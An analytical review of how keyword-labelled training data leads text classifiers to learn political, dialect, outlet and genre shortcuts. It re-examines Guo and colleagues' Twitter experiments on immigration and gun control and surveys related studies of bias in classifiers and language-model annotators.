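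The researchers then deleted each text's matching keywords before training the classifier that judged the labels. They kept the half of the labels with the highest confidence and trained a new classifier on those. When they sorted the discussion-group posts into five broad subjects, accuracy rose from 80.1% with all the keyword labels to 86.4%. Using only the correct labels, which requires knowing the answers, gave 90.6%, so deletion recovered about 60% of the accuracy lost to wrong labels.

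Deleting words at random worked about as well, even though it doesn't require knowing the keywords. Suppose a text contains one keyword and n other words that indicate its subject, and each word has a probability p of being deleted. The chance of losing the keyword but keeping at least one of the other words is p(1 − pⁿ). For a typical discussion-group post, with n around 140, this chance peaks at 96%, when p is about 0.97. For a tweet with ten such words, it peaks at only 72%, when p is about 0.79. Deleting the keywords was clearly important, because accuracy fell well below that of ordinary random deletion when the researchers deleted other words at random but always kept the keywords.

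Neither keyword deletion nor random deletion removes a group's style. After the researcher deletes every keyword from the 750 relevant posts in the archive, 80% of those posts are still Blue. The Blue hashtag still appears in 17% of them and in 12.5% of the irrelevant posts, so its likelihood ratio remains 1.36. Random deletion removes the hashtag at the same rate from relevant and irrelevant posts, so it doesn't change the ratio either.

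Deleting the keywords could even make the classifier rely more on style. A classifier that sees the keywords can predict the labels perfectly without using the hashtag, but once they are deleted, the best remaining way to predict the labels is to combine the subject with the author's camp, as the classifier that gave 0.54 to the Blue post and 0.135 to the Red one did. The 2023 experiments couldn't have detected this, because they measured accuracy by subject and not by group of authors. Their results do support deletion as a way to stop a classifier from memorising the keyword list. Removing the group's style as well requires another method, such as training the classifier so that its internal representation doesn't reveal the author's camp.

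### What happens to the other side's posts

The keyword list in the example misses 850 relevant Red posts and 400 relevant Blue ones. This harms the classifier mainly by leaving too few Red posts among the relevant examples. When the subject is rare, few of the missed posts end up among the irrelevant examples. The archive has 499,250 posts without a keyword, so a random draw of 750 would include about two relevant ones.

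This changes if the researcher uses a smaller, more political source. Suppose the same 2,000 relevant posts come from a forum with 10,000 posts. Now about 100 of the 750 examples labeled irrelevant are about immigration, and more than two thirds of those are Red.

The phrase "illegal alien" shows how much this matters. Suppose it isn't on the list but occurs in 15 of the 150 Red posts that the list matched and in 340 of the 850 that it missed:

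| Source of irrelevant examples | Share of relevant examples with the phrase | Share of irrelevant examples with the phrase | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole archive | 2% | 0.07% | 29 |
| Political forum | 2% | 3.7% | 0.54 |
| Forum, leaving out posts with the phrase | 2% | 0% | infinite |

In the large archive, the phrase is strong evidence of relevance even though it is not on the keyword list, because people rarely use it when discussing anything else. In the forum, the same phrase is evidence against relevance, so the classifier would give posts lower relevance scores for using the other camp's name for the subject.

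Excluding posts that contain the phrase from the irrelevant examples avoids this. The phrase then occurs only in posts labelled relevant, so the classifier will tend to treat it as a sign of the topic. However, the researcher has to know the phrase in advance, and could then have added it to the list. Excluding those posts also does little about style words. The Blue hashtag's ratio in the forum would be about 1.4 either way.

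Guo and colleagues drew their irrelevant tweets from those without "any keyword", which could mean any of the 29 immigration keywords or only those on the leaning list in use. The difference is small for the Blue-leaning immigration list. About 8,900 of the roughly 6.3 million training tweets contained keywords only from outside that list, so a random draw of 17,755 irrelevant examples would have included about 25 of them. The experiment therefore mostly tests what happens when the relevant examples lean one way, not the harsher situation in the forum, where the other camp's relevant posts make up a noticeable part of the irrelevant examples.

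### A common effect of topic and group

In the archive, topic and group are unrelated, since 0.4% of each camp's posts are about immigration. A post contains a keyword only if it is about immigration and its author uses the words on the list, which Blue authors do more often. The keyword is therefore a common effect of topic and group, and sorting cases by a common effect can make unrelated causes look related.

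Blue authors wrote four times as many of the posts with a keyword as Red authors did, so the classifier learns that Blue language is a sign of relevance. Among the posts without a keyword, Red posts are about twice as likely as Blue posts to be relevant (850 of 249,850, or 0.34%, compared with 400 of 249,400, or 0.16%). The lack of a keyword is fairly good evidence that a Blue post isn't about immigration, but weak evidence that a Red post isn't, because the list misses most of the relevant Red posts.

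The researcher needs a classifier for the posts without a keyword, since a text search already finds the others. Among posts without a keyword, a Red post is about twice as likely to be relevant as a Blue one, but the classifier has learned to favour Blue. It will therefore tend to add more posts from Blue to the keyword matches, although the keyword list already covered that camp well.

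## What happened when classifiers were trained on one side's keywords?

By the reasoning above, a classifier trained on one camp's keywords should retrieve too many of that camp's posts and miss relevant posts from the other. Guo and colleagues tested this on real tweets by training classifiers on Blue-leaning keywords, Red-leaning keywords and the full expert lists, then comparing the accuracy and political lean of what each retrieved.

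### The tweets and their authors

The archive builds on *Quantifying Content Polarization on Twitter* (2017), by Yan, Wen and colleagues. They listed both candidates' followers on 30 August 2016 and again a week after the election, and kept the people who followed only one candidate on both dates. They then drew a sample of these followers with the same mix of quiet and busy accounts. Guo and colleagues took tweets from June 2016 to February 2017, removed emoji, links and usernames, and set aside a tenth for testing.

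People can follow a politician without supporting them, so Yan, Wen and colleagues checked which campaign hashtags the two groups used. In samples of similar size, they counted 2,128 cases of #MakeAmericaGreatAgain among Trump followers and 107 among Clinton followers. #ImWithHer was less one-sided, with 4,419 cases among Clinton followers and 1,139 among Trump followers. Some of those 1,139 were probably mocking, but the Red group may also include a fair number of people who followed Trump without supporting him.

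Labelling some authors with the wrong camp moves the log odds ratio towards zero. Suppose Blue authors wrote 90% of the relevant tweets and half of all the others, so the true odds ratio is 9. If one author in ten on each side has the wrong label, the Blue share of relevant tweets appears as 82% and the odds ratio falls to about 4.6. The real leans in the experiment were therefore probably somewhat larger than the published ones.

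The training and test tweets also seem to come from the same months. Each keyword list matched eight or nine times as many tweets in the training data as in the test data. A random split would produce such similar ratios, but a split by date probably wouldn't, because interest in both subjects rose and fell with events such as the House Democrats' sit-in of June 2016, whose slogan was #NoBillNoBreak. If so, the classifiers weren't tested on gun control tweets from a later month with new slogans, and their results are probably better than a researcher would get on next year's tweets.

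### The training sets and the models

Guo and colleagues built three keyword-labelled training sets for each subject:

| Training set | Keywords | Relevant examples | Matching tweets in test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 9 | 17,755 | 2,061 |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | 14 | 8,606 | 947 |
| Immigration, full list | 29 | 26,642 | 3,007 |
| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 12 | 4,340 | 486 |
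| Gun control, Red-leaning | 14 | 4,218 | 509 |
| Gun control, full list | 34 | 9,244 | 1,049 |

The Blue-leaning immigration set has twice as many relevant examples as the Red-leaning one, and both use fewer keywords than the full list. So if a classifier trained on the Red-leaning set does worse than one trained on the full list, the cause could be the political lean, the shorter keyword list or the smaller number of examples. A politically mixed set of about 8,600 tweets would have helped separate these causes, but the experiment didn't include one.

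Guo and colleagues trained three classifiers on each set. Two pass word vectors from GloVe or ELMo to a small network that processes the tweet in both directions. For the third, they added an output layer to BERT and trained the whole network.

GloVe dates from 2014 and the other two models from 2018, and all three are much smaller than current language models. Researchers continued to train classifiers on keyword labels for some time after that. *Affective Polarization and Dynamics of Information Spread in Online Networks* (2023) describes a detector that takes keywords from Wikipedia pages about an issue, uses them to label tweets, and trains a transformer, the same kind of network as BERT, on those tweets. Researchers can now skip the keyword labels. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026), a language model follows written guidelines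 to sort each tweet into "not political" or one of three political categories. The figures below don't show how such a model would behave.

### How people judged relevance

Guo and colleagues knew each author's camp, so they could calculate the lean from all of a classifier's top tweets (3,000 for immigration, 1,000 for gun control). To measure relevance, they had Amazon Mechanical Turk workers who had passed a qualification test judge a random 100 of these tweets for each model. Two workers judged each tweet, a third joined if they disagreed, and some tweets with known answers served as a check. Average accuracy and agreement were both above 90%.

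The guidelines can raise or lower a classifier's measured accuracy, depending on the keywords it learned. A short tweet such as "This is good. #NoBillNoBreak" counts as relevant, so a classifier can be marked correct for recognising a slogan from its own training list. But "PrayForOrlando", a hashtag from after the June 2016 nightclub shooting, is on the expert list for gun control, and the guidelines count a tweet of sympathy that uses it as irrelevant. A classifier that learned such a keyword would lose accuracy.

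### Accuracy beyond the keywords

The next table gives precision at 3,000 for immigration and at 1,000 for gun control. The keyword search retrieves only tweets that contain a keyword from the training set.

| Training set | Keyword search | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | 0.29 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
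| Immigration, full list | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Gun control, Red-leaning | 0.46 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| Gun control, full list | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

The score of 0.29 for Red-leaning immigration keywords is low mostly because few tweets matched them. Only 947 test tweets contained one, so the search could fill at most 32% of the 3,000 places. The score is consistent with about 92% of the matches being relevant and the empty places being counted as errors. For the other three one-sided searches, the equivalent figure is 90% to 96%. Keyword search was precise but found too few tweets, and the classifiers scored higher because they could keep filling places after the keyword matches ran out.

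The classifiers did find relevant tweets that contained none of their training keywords. ELMo, trained on the Red-leaning immigration keywords, scored 0.69, or about 2,070 relevant tweets out of 3,000. At most 947 of those could contain a training keyword, so at least 1,100 did not. The margin of error from 100 judgements is about 270 tweets, far too small to explain the result. The classifiers had therefore learned something about immigration beyond their keyword list. The evidence is weaker for BERT trained on Red-leaning gun control keywords. It found about 590 relevant tweets, and 509 test tweets contained a keyword, so the difference is within the margin of error.

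Classifiers trained on the full lists did about as well as a text search. The cutoffs are close to the number of tweets that matched the full list, so a classifier that had learned only the list would score nearly the same as the search. These results therefore can't show whether the classifiers had learned anything more.

Guo and colleagues also measured precision separately for each camp's tweets. They report that it was generally higher for the camp the training set favoured, except when the classifiers were trained on Blue-leaning immigration keywords. Counting each model separately, this pattern holds in 7 of the 12 comparisons, which is close to what chance would give. Only two of the gaps are clearly larger than the sampling error, and they go in opposite directions. When GloVe was trained on Blue-leaning gun control keywords, 81% of the Blue tweets it retrieved were on topic, compared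 with 59% of the Red ones. When it was trained on Blue-leaning immigration keywords, the figures were 72% for Blue tweets and 89% for Red ones.

Precision by camp is a poor guide to which side a classifier favours, because higher precision for Red tweets may itself be a symptom of bias against them. If Blue style raises a tweet's score and Red style lowers it, a Red tweet needs stronger signs of the topic than a Blue tweet to reach the top 3,000. The Red tweets that reach it would then be more reliably relevant, and the precision figures would leave out the ones that don't.

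### How much of the lean survived

The log odds ratios below compare each training set with the tweets that the classifiers retrieved after training on it:

| Training set | Lean of training set | GloVe | ELMo | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | −0.16 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Immigration, full list | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
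| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 2.08 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Gun control, Red-leaning | −0.29 | −0.08 | −0.02 | 0.05 |
| Gun control, full list | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.62 |

The largest change was for gun control classifiers trained on Blue keywords. The training set's value of 2.08 means that the odds of a Blue author were 8 to 1 relative to the other tweets. Among the tweets the classifiers retrieved, the odds were 2.3 to 1 for GloVe and ELMo and 2.6 to 1 for BERT. The retrieved tweets still leaned clearly Blue, but much less than the training set. For immigration classifiers trained on Blue keywords, the training set leaned less Blue to begin with, and the retrieved tweets kept at least about three quarters of that lean.

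Guo and colleagues describe the fall from 2.08 to 0.82 as a 61% reduction in bias, but much of it follows from the number of tweets each classifier had to return. That number was 1,000, and only 486 test tweets contained a Blue-leaning gun control keyword. Suppose a classifier ranked all 486 at the top, which is plausible because those keywords had predicted the label perfectly in training. At a ratio of 8 to 1, about 432 of them would be by Blue authors. If the classifier then filled the other 514 places with random tweets from an evenly split archive, the log odds ratio would be about 0.80. The real classifiers returned far more relevant tweets than random filling would have, since at least 74% of their tweets were relevant. But random filling would have reduced the lean just as much, so the reduction alone isn't evidence that a model was robust to the bias.

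The Red-leaning training sets lean only slightly Red, with odds of a Red author of 1.2 to 1 for immigration and 1.3 to 1 for gun control. This is because Guo and colleagues scored each keyword against a full list that leaned Blue. They call these training sets strongly biased, which fairly describes the Blue-leaning gun control set. The experiment has no equally lopsided Red set, so it can't show whether a strong Red lean would persist after training to the same degree.

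### Did BERT suffer most?

Guo and colleagues conclude that ELMo was the most robust to biased training data and BERT the least. With 100 judged tweets per model, the difference in precision between two models has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. BERT's precision was 12 points lower than ELMo's for the Blue-trained immigration classifiers and 16 points lower for the Red-trained gun control classifiers. Those gaps are probably real, though with this many comparisons one such gap could easily be due to chance. The two models tied for Red-trained immigration, and BERT had the highest precision of the three models for Blue-trained gun control, at 0.79.

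Averaged over the four one-sided training sets, precision was 0.77 for ELMo, 0.71 for GloVe and 0.70 for BERT. The data give some evidence that ELMo did best, but almost none that BERT did worse than GloVe. BERT was not measurably worse than GloVe in any setting, and the largest gap between them was 7 points.

BERT didn't consistently keep the strongest lean either. It did in Blue-trained gun control (a log odds ratio of 0.94, against 0.82 for GloVe), but GloVe kept a stronger lean than BERT in Blue-trained immigration (0.69 against 0.62). Even with all 1,000 retrieved tweets, treated as a random sample, the gun control figures have a margin of error of about 0.14. The margin for immigration is smaller, at about 0.08, but so are the gaps between models.

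Chance also affects training. A neural network trained twice on the same examples can make different errors, because it starts from different random settings and gets the examples in a different order. Guo and colleagues report one result per model and training set, without a spread over repeated runs, so a gap between two models could be partly due to chance. They also suggest that larger models spread more bias, but the evidence for this is weak because they compared only three models, which also differ in design.

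### Is zero the unbiased value?

Tweets matching the full keyword lists leaned Blue by 0.51 for immigration and 0.61 for gun control, which suggests that the two camps didn't write about these subjects equally often. But Guo and colleagues measure bias from zero, which makes the Red-trained classifiers look almost unbiased and the Blue-trained ones look badly biased.

There is also a tension in how Guo and colleagues treat the full keyword list. They use it as a stand-in for the relevant tweets when they score individual keywords. If it is good enough for that, its lean is also the best available estimate of the true mix. But when they assess the classifiers' output, they call the same lean a slight bias towards Blue and measure from zero.

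Measuring from the full list instead reverses the result. This is a rereading of their data, not a conclusion they draw:

| Classifiers trained on | Log odds ratio of output | Distance from the full list's lean |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Blue-leaning | 0.60 to 0.69 | 0.09 to 0.18 too Blue |
| Immigration, Red-leaning | 0.10 to 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.41 too Red |
| Gun control, Blue-leaning | 0.82 to 0.94 | 0.21 to 0.33 too Blue |
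| Gun control, Red-leaning | −0.08 to 0.05 | 0.56 to 0.69 too Red |

On this reading, the Red-trained classifiers are further off than the Blue-trained ones for both subjects and all three models. Their outputs near zero would mean they had missed many Blue tweets, or had replaced them with irrelevant tweets from both camps. BERT's ranking also changes. Its value of 0.05 for Red-trained gun control is the furthest of the three from the training set's lean and the closest to the full list's, so BERT would have spread the least bias there, although it supposedly spreads the most.

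The Red-trained immigration classifiers give some independent evidence that the true mix leans Blue. If they had put all 947 keyword matches at the top and filled the remaining 2,053 places at random, the log odds ratio would have been about −0.05. The actual values were 0.10 to 0.14, so the tweets they added must have leaned Blue, even though nothing in their training favoured Blue authors. The simplest explanation is that Blue authors wrote many of the relevant tweets that the Red-leaning keyword list missed. As before, this assumes that the archive is evenly split and that the keyword matches are at the top.

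The full lists are not ground truth, though. Only 86% of the top matches for immigration and 83% for gun control were relevant, and if the irrelevant ones were mostly Blue, the true lean is smaller. The lists may also lack Red phrases that none of the experts thought of. Guo and colleagues rely on King and colleagues for the idea that pooling keywords from diverse experts reduces bias, but they don't report how many experts they asked or the experts' politics. The Polish data of Di Bona and colleagues give some support for using broad lists, but they don't show that a value of 0.51 or 0.61 is accurate for a single issue in another country.

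Evidence from outside the archive could even suggest that Red talks more about immigration and guns, though people don't tweet in proportion to their concern. Pew Research Center's *How voters view the country's problems* (2016) found that 66% of Trump supporters called immigration a very big problem, compared with 38% of all registered voters. For guns, HuffPost's *We The Tweeple* found "NRA", the initials of the main US gun-rights lobby, in the profiles of 3,521 Trump followers and 451 Clinton followers. But the archive runs into February 2017, after Trump's travel ban had set off protests, and the two most Blue-leaning immigration keywords were "nobannowall" and "muslimban". A few weeks of protest can make one side talk more about a subject that usually matters more to the other.

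The true value could therefore lie above or below zero and change from month to month. The training sets did affect the output, because the same models retrieved a much more Blue set of tweets after training on Blue-leaning keywords than after training on Red-leaning ones. For gun control, the gap was between 0.86 and 0.90 for each model. This gap doesn't depend on the reference point, which matters only for deciding which of the two outputs is further from the truth.

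### The tweets that nobody counted

Guo and colleagues expected that training on mostly Blue examples would lower recall for Red tweets in particular. They also asked whether a biased classifier retrieves fewer tweets from the other camp or less relevant ones. Testing either idea requires recall for each group, which they could not calculate because they had no count of the relevant tweets outside the top 3,000 or 1,000.

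ELMo had the best result of the classifiers trained on Blue immigration keywords, but its published figures don't show whether it found the same share of each side's relevant tweets. Its precision and lean imply that it retrieved about 1,650 relevant Blue tweets and 940 relevant Red ones, if the rest of the archive was evenly split. All of its published figures would be the same if the test data held 2,200 relevant Blue tweets and either 1,250 or 3,000 relevant Red ones. In the first case, ELMo found 75% of each side's relevant tweets, despite its one-sided training. In the second, it found 75% of the Blue ones and only 31% of the Red ones.

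## Do other datasets and newer models show the same behaviour?

Researchers have found similar shortcuts in classifiers that detect abuse, ideology and political content. The clearest examples date from 2019 and 2020 and involve models that are now obsolete. These examples are still useful evidence because the shortcuts came from how people gathered the texts, and many researchers still gather texts the same way.

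### Football as a sign of abuse

Abusive posts, like posts on a single issue, are rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. People who build abuse datasets therefore often search for words that tend to accompany abuse, then label the matches by hand. The most widely used dataset at the time had 16,165 tweets, collected in this way from 17 starting search terms. Many of the abusive tweets in it were sexist remarks about women commentating on football, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse.

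Wiegand and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on this dataset and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It marked 70% of them as abusive, when at most 5% were.

Hand labelling didn't prevent this. Even if every tweet was labelled correctly, the dataset could still mislead the classifier because it contained so few ordinary tweets about football. The same applies to a topic classifier if people label only posts that match a keyword list, as Hemmatian and colleagues' annotators did.

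An ordinary test wouldn't have revealed the problem either. On held-out tweets from the same dataset, the classifier had an F1 of 80.5. F1 is a score out of 100 that combines precision and recall, averaged here over the abusive and non-abusive classes. Removing 25 words unrelated to abuse, such as "football", lowered it to 74.7. On five other datasets of abusive language, the classifier scored only 53.0 to 61.7. But a classifier trained on a mostly random sample of Wikipedia comments scored 85.8 on a mostly random sample of tweets. That was almost as high as the 87.3 for a classifier trained on tweets from that same sample.

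In the football dataset, two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and one account wrote 99% of the racist ones. A classifier could do well by learning how three people write, much as a topic classifier can do well on keyword-labelled data by learning how one group writes.

Comparing whole datasets mixes the effect of the search terms with the effect of the source, since Wikipedia comments differ from tweets in many ways. *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Razo and Kübler, 2020) separates the two effects by comparing random samples with topic samples from the same source. The topic samples contained only posts with words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism". For Wikipedia comments, F1 on abusive posts was 65.6 with random samples and 52.0 with topic samples. For comments from another platform, the scores were 33.7 and 28.9.

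Razo and Kübler conclude that the source of the data can matter more than the sampling method. This is a good reason to be careful when comparing datasets, but their results don't rule out shortcuts like the football one. They tested each classifier on posts from the same kind of sample it had trained on, so a word that was misleading elsewhere would still have helped in their test.

### A dialect as a sign of offence

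The closest parallel to Blue and Red language is dialect. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied classifiers trained on tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for offensiveness. They used a separate program to estimate whether each tweet was in African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, or in what they call White-aligned English.

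The first dataset contained about 25,000 tweets, and its creators started from 1,000 terms in a hate speech database. A classifier trained on it marked 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English. The classifier for a second dataset of about 100,000 tweets, collected differently, marked 26.0% of the non-abusive tweets in African American English as abusive, compared with 4.5% of those in White-aligned English.

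The first classifier's overall accuracy was nevertheless higher for African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%. This is probably because most tweets in that dialect had the label "offensive", so a classifier that nearly always chose that label for them would usually be right. A topic classifier could likewise have similar accuracy on Blue and Red posts but make quite different errors on each.

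Part of the bias here was in the hand labels. Sap and colleagues asked new crowdworkers to rate whether 1,351 tweets could offend anyone. On a scale from 0 to 1, tweets in African American English had an average rating of 0.55, which fell to 0.44 when the instructions drew attention to the dialect or to the author's likely race. If the original labels were too harsh, the 46.3% probably understates the problem, because it leaves out harmless tweets that the original crowdworkers had also called offensive.

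Labels for topic relevance are probably less exposed to this. Whether a tweet concerns immigration is less subjective than whether it could offend someone. Agreement was above 90% in the study by Guo and colleagues, compared with 76% between pairs of raters here.

### News outlets as a sign of ideology

A classifier can also learn to recognise the source of a text. In *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers to label news articles as left, centre or right. They used 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, each labelled individually by AllSides, a website that rates political leaning. The labels of 97% of the articles matched those of their outlets, so a classifier could get most labels right by recognising the outlet, with little use of the article's political content.

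To see whether this happened, they tested every classifier on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. One version had trained on other articles from those outlets and the other had not. They compared BERT with an LSTM, an older and much smaller kind of neural network:

| Training data | LSTM accuracy | BERT accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Includes other articles from the 12 outlets | 66.2% | 79.8% |
| Leaves out the 12 outlets | 32.3% | 36.8% |

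Always choosing the most common label would have scored 41.7%, so neither model had learned anything about ideology that carried over to new outlets. The second training set was about 14% smaller, far too little to explain the drop. In a separate test, BERT correctly identified which of 73 outlets had published an article 80% of the time, even though Baly and colleagues had removed author and outlet names from the texts.

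This is a reason for caution about any test that splits posts at random, because the training and test data then usually contain posts by the same accounts, and a classifier can benefit from recognising who wrote them. The experiment by Guo and colleagues probably had this weakness too, but it used millions of tweets from many accounts, so recognising any one author would help much less than recognising one of 73 outlets.

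### Genre as a sign of politics

A classifier for political content in general needs non-political examples, and the choice of those examples can create another shortcut. In *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts*, Volf and Simko (2025) combined existing datasets into a large collection for this task and counted a text as political if its main topic was politics.

Their non-political texts number about 1.28 million. Reviews, recipes and film plots make up about a third of them, textbooks and Reddit posts about 43%, and news only 14%. Of the roughly 550,000 political texts, about 74% are news. Knowing that a text is news would therefore multiply the odds that it is political by about five (74% divided by 14%). A classifier trained on this collection could learn to separate news from other writing and still get most answers right.

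One of the news datasets contained 100,000 articles with ratings of their outlets' political leaning, so Volf and Simko first labelled them all political. The best existing model they tested did well on every other dataset but matched only 33% of these labels. When they read the articles it had classified as non-political, they found that most really were non-political. The labels were wrong because outlets with a political leaning also publish plenty of articles about other things.

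Volf and Simko then removed the articles that the model classified as non-political with more than 99% confidence. This must have improved the labels, but the threshold is less strict than it sounds, because the model's confidence was above 99% in about 90% of all cases.

They also trained classifiers on all but one of 28 datasets and tested them on the one left out. Average F1 was between 91.0 and 93.3, only 4 to 5 points lower than on familiar datasets. They take this as a sign that detecting political text is fairly easy. However, leaving out a dataset doesn't remove its genre from the training data. A classifier that has never seen restaurant reviews from Yelp can still recognise them as reviews if it has trained on reviews from Amazon. A harder test would use political and non-political texts of the same genre, such as news articles about an election and about a film festival.

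### Do larger models pass on more bias?

Training could change all 110 million of BERT's parameters but only 3 million in Guo and colleagues' ELMo classifier. They pointed to this nearly 40-fold difference and conjectured that big, complex models are more likely to pass on bias. But the two models were similar in total size, because ELMo's pretrained network has about 94 million more parameters, which they seem to have kept fixed.

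Other early results conflict on the effect of model size. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, found that enlarging an image classifier could increase its errors on rare groups even while its average accuracy improved. A model with spare capacity can use the shortcut for most examples and memorise the exceptions. In the archive with the Blue-leaning keyword list, the exceptions would be the 150 labelled Red posts.

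Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) were more optimistic in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations Using Pre-trained Language Models*. They found that pretrained models could generalise from a small number of training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Without these counterexamples, much of the advantage disappeared.

Keyword-labelled data can include relevant Red posts and irrelevant Blue posts, which are counterexamples to the rule that Blue style means immigration. They include no counterexamples to the keyword list, because the list determined the labels. By this reasoning, pretraining could help a classifier rely less on style, but it wouldn't stop the classifier from copying the list.

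When Baly and colleagues withheld the test outlets from training, BERT's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points and the much smaller LSTM's fell by 34, so BERT had gained more from recognising outlets. BERT was still slightly more accurate than the LSTM on unseen outlets.

Volf and Simko found the opposite pattern when they trained classifiers to label texts as left, centre or right, with a larger model losing less on new datasets than a smaller one. They trained on nine datasets at a time and tested on a tenth. The smaller model, pretrained on political news, had an average F1 of 84.9 on familiar datasets and 64.1 on new ones. The larger, general-purpose model's average F1 fell from 75.4 to 66.2. The models also differed in pretraining and tuning, so size may not explain the difference.

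Larger models can learn shortcuts. In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three language models, meaning they continued training them on labelled examples. The models had 0.5, 1 and 7 billion parameters, and the largest was more than 60 times the size of BERT. In one experiment, they put a marker at the start of every negative film review and left the positive ones unmarked.

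Before this training, the smallest model judged about 87% of reviews correctly. Afterwards it got about 51% right on a balanced test set, roughly the same as guessing. Although the model could already do the task, it learned during fine-tuning to follow the marker instead, because the marker predicted the training labels perfectly.

A listed keyword predicts the labels in keyword-labelled data as perfectly as the marker did, so general knowledge of language doesn't guarantee that a fine-tuned model will learn the topic. The comparison probably overstates the danger, because "asylum" is related to immigration, while the marker was unrelated to a film's quality. Stopping training early can also help, as Zhu and colleagues found with RoBERTa.

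Sun and Troitskii also used four ordinary datasets, including online comments in which mentions of certain identity groups often coincided with the label "toxic". All three models learned shortcuts from them. But the experiment tested a method for removing shortcuts afterwards, and the reported reductions don't show whether the 7-billion-parameter model had relied on shortcuts less than the smallest one. The evidence so far is therefore against treating size as either a cause of bias or a protection against it. The training data and how much of the model the training can change seem to matter at least as much as size.

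### Replacing examples with a definition

Researchers can now classify posts without labelled examples by giving a large language model a written definition of the topic, such as "immigration, including borders, asylum and deportation", and asking for a yes or no on each post. The best model in Volf and Simko's test of political content works similarly. It predicts whether the statement "This text is about politics" fits a given text, and it was 90.4% accurate on a mixture of all their datasets.

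This removes the main cause of the bias in the earlier examples. Relevance no longer depends on a keyword list, so a Red post about "illegal aliens" doesn't have a labelling propensity of 0 just because the phrase is missing from it. The benefit is smaller if the researcher still uses keywords to collect the posts, as Joh and colleagues did.

The researcher also still has to word the definition in the prompt. The guidelines that Guo and colleagues gave their annotators mention borders and immigrant crime as well as immigrants' rights and the travel ban. A prompt that mentioned only rights and the travel ban could make a model less likely to recognise posts about borders and crime, much as a keyword list with half its terms missing would. A model may also apply its own idea of a category instead of the definition it is given. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) investigate this possibility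 in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels*.

Changing the prompt can change the results considerably. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) tested three small open models, each with 7 billion parameters, on tweets about abortion. Human labellers marked 67.5% of the tweets as against abortion, 16.4% as in favour and the rest as neither. With a neutral prompt, two of the models each labelled 43.9% as against, and the third labelled 27.9%. Asking one of the first two to reason step by step raised its figure to 53.9%, the closest to the human figure in any condition but still almost 14 points too low.

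The models had misclassified many of the opposing tweets as "neither". If one camp had written most of those tweets, this error would make the camp look less opinionated than it was. The researchers don't claim that the pattern holds for every political subject. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, the models' errors went in different directions across the six labelling tasks, so correcting for a single expected bias wouldn't work.

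### Party names and partisan style

A model can also respond to clues about who wrote a text. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They prepared five versions of each statement, one without a party name and four that attributed it to different parties. They then asked four language models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Llama, to classify each version as positive, negative or neutral about immigration.

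The next table gives the change in percentage points compared with the version that named no party. The figures for the People's Party are calculated from the published coefficients:

| Party named | Labelled positive | Labelled negative |
|---|---|---|
| Greens (left) | +13.9 | −10.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | +6.7 | −5.6 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | about −2 | about +2 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | −15.9 | +17.2 |

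The effect for the People's Party was statistically clear only when the analysis allowed for differences between statements. The reported effects are averages over all 200 statements, many of which were probably clear enough that a party name made little difference. For a statement of average wording, the results imply that naming the Greens raised the chance of a positive label from roughly 14% to 60%, or about 46 percentage points. In an earlier experiment with human coders, the corresponding increase was 22 percentage points. Those coders responded only to the Greens and the Freedom Party, not to the two centrist parties.

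Knowing the party is arguably evidence about stance. "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" is vague, and a reader who knows which party wrote it can better guess what it means. The party should matter much less for relevance, because the sentence is about immigration whoever wrote it. The experiment therefore shows that models use party names when they label political text, but not that #MAGA would make a model more or less likely to call a post relevant.

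A similar problem can arise without any party name. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* compared news articles from AllSides and found that an article's tone towards its topic affected the ideology labels given by prompted models more than those given by experts. It also reports that fine-tuning often brought the models closer to the experts.

A model can often infer the author's party from the text. Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, gave a language model 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress and examined the numbers it computed internally for each one. A single direction in those numbers separated Republican from Democratic tweets well. A random Republican tweet was further toward the Republican end than a random Democratic tweet about 94% of the time. Strengthening or removing the component along this direction while the model was writing changed its output systematically,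 so the model was using the information and not just storing it.

Political leaning is probably harder to detect in ordinary users than in politicians. Volf and Simko cite earlier research in which classifiers were over 90% accurate on tweets by politicians and other politically vocal users, but barely 65% accurate on tweets by ordinary users. Tam's experiment also examined text that a model generates, so it doesn't show whether the same component affects yes-or-no judgements about a topic.

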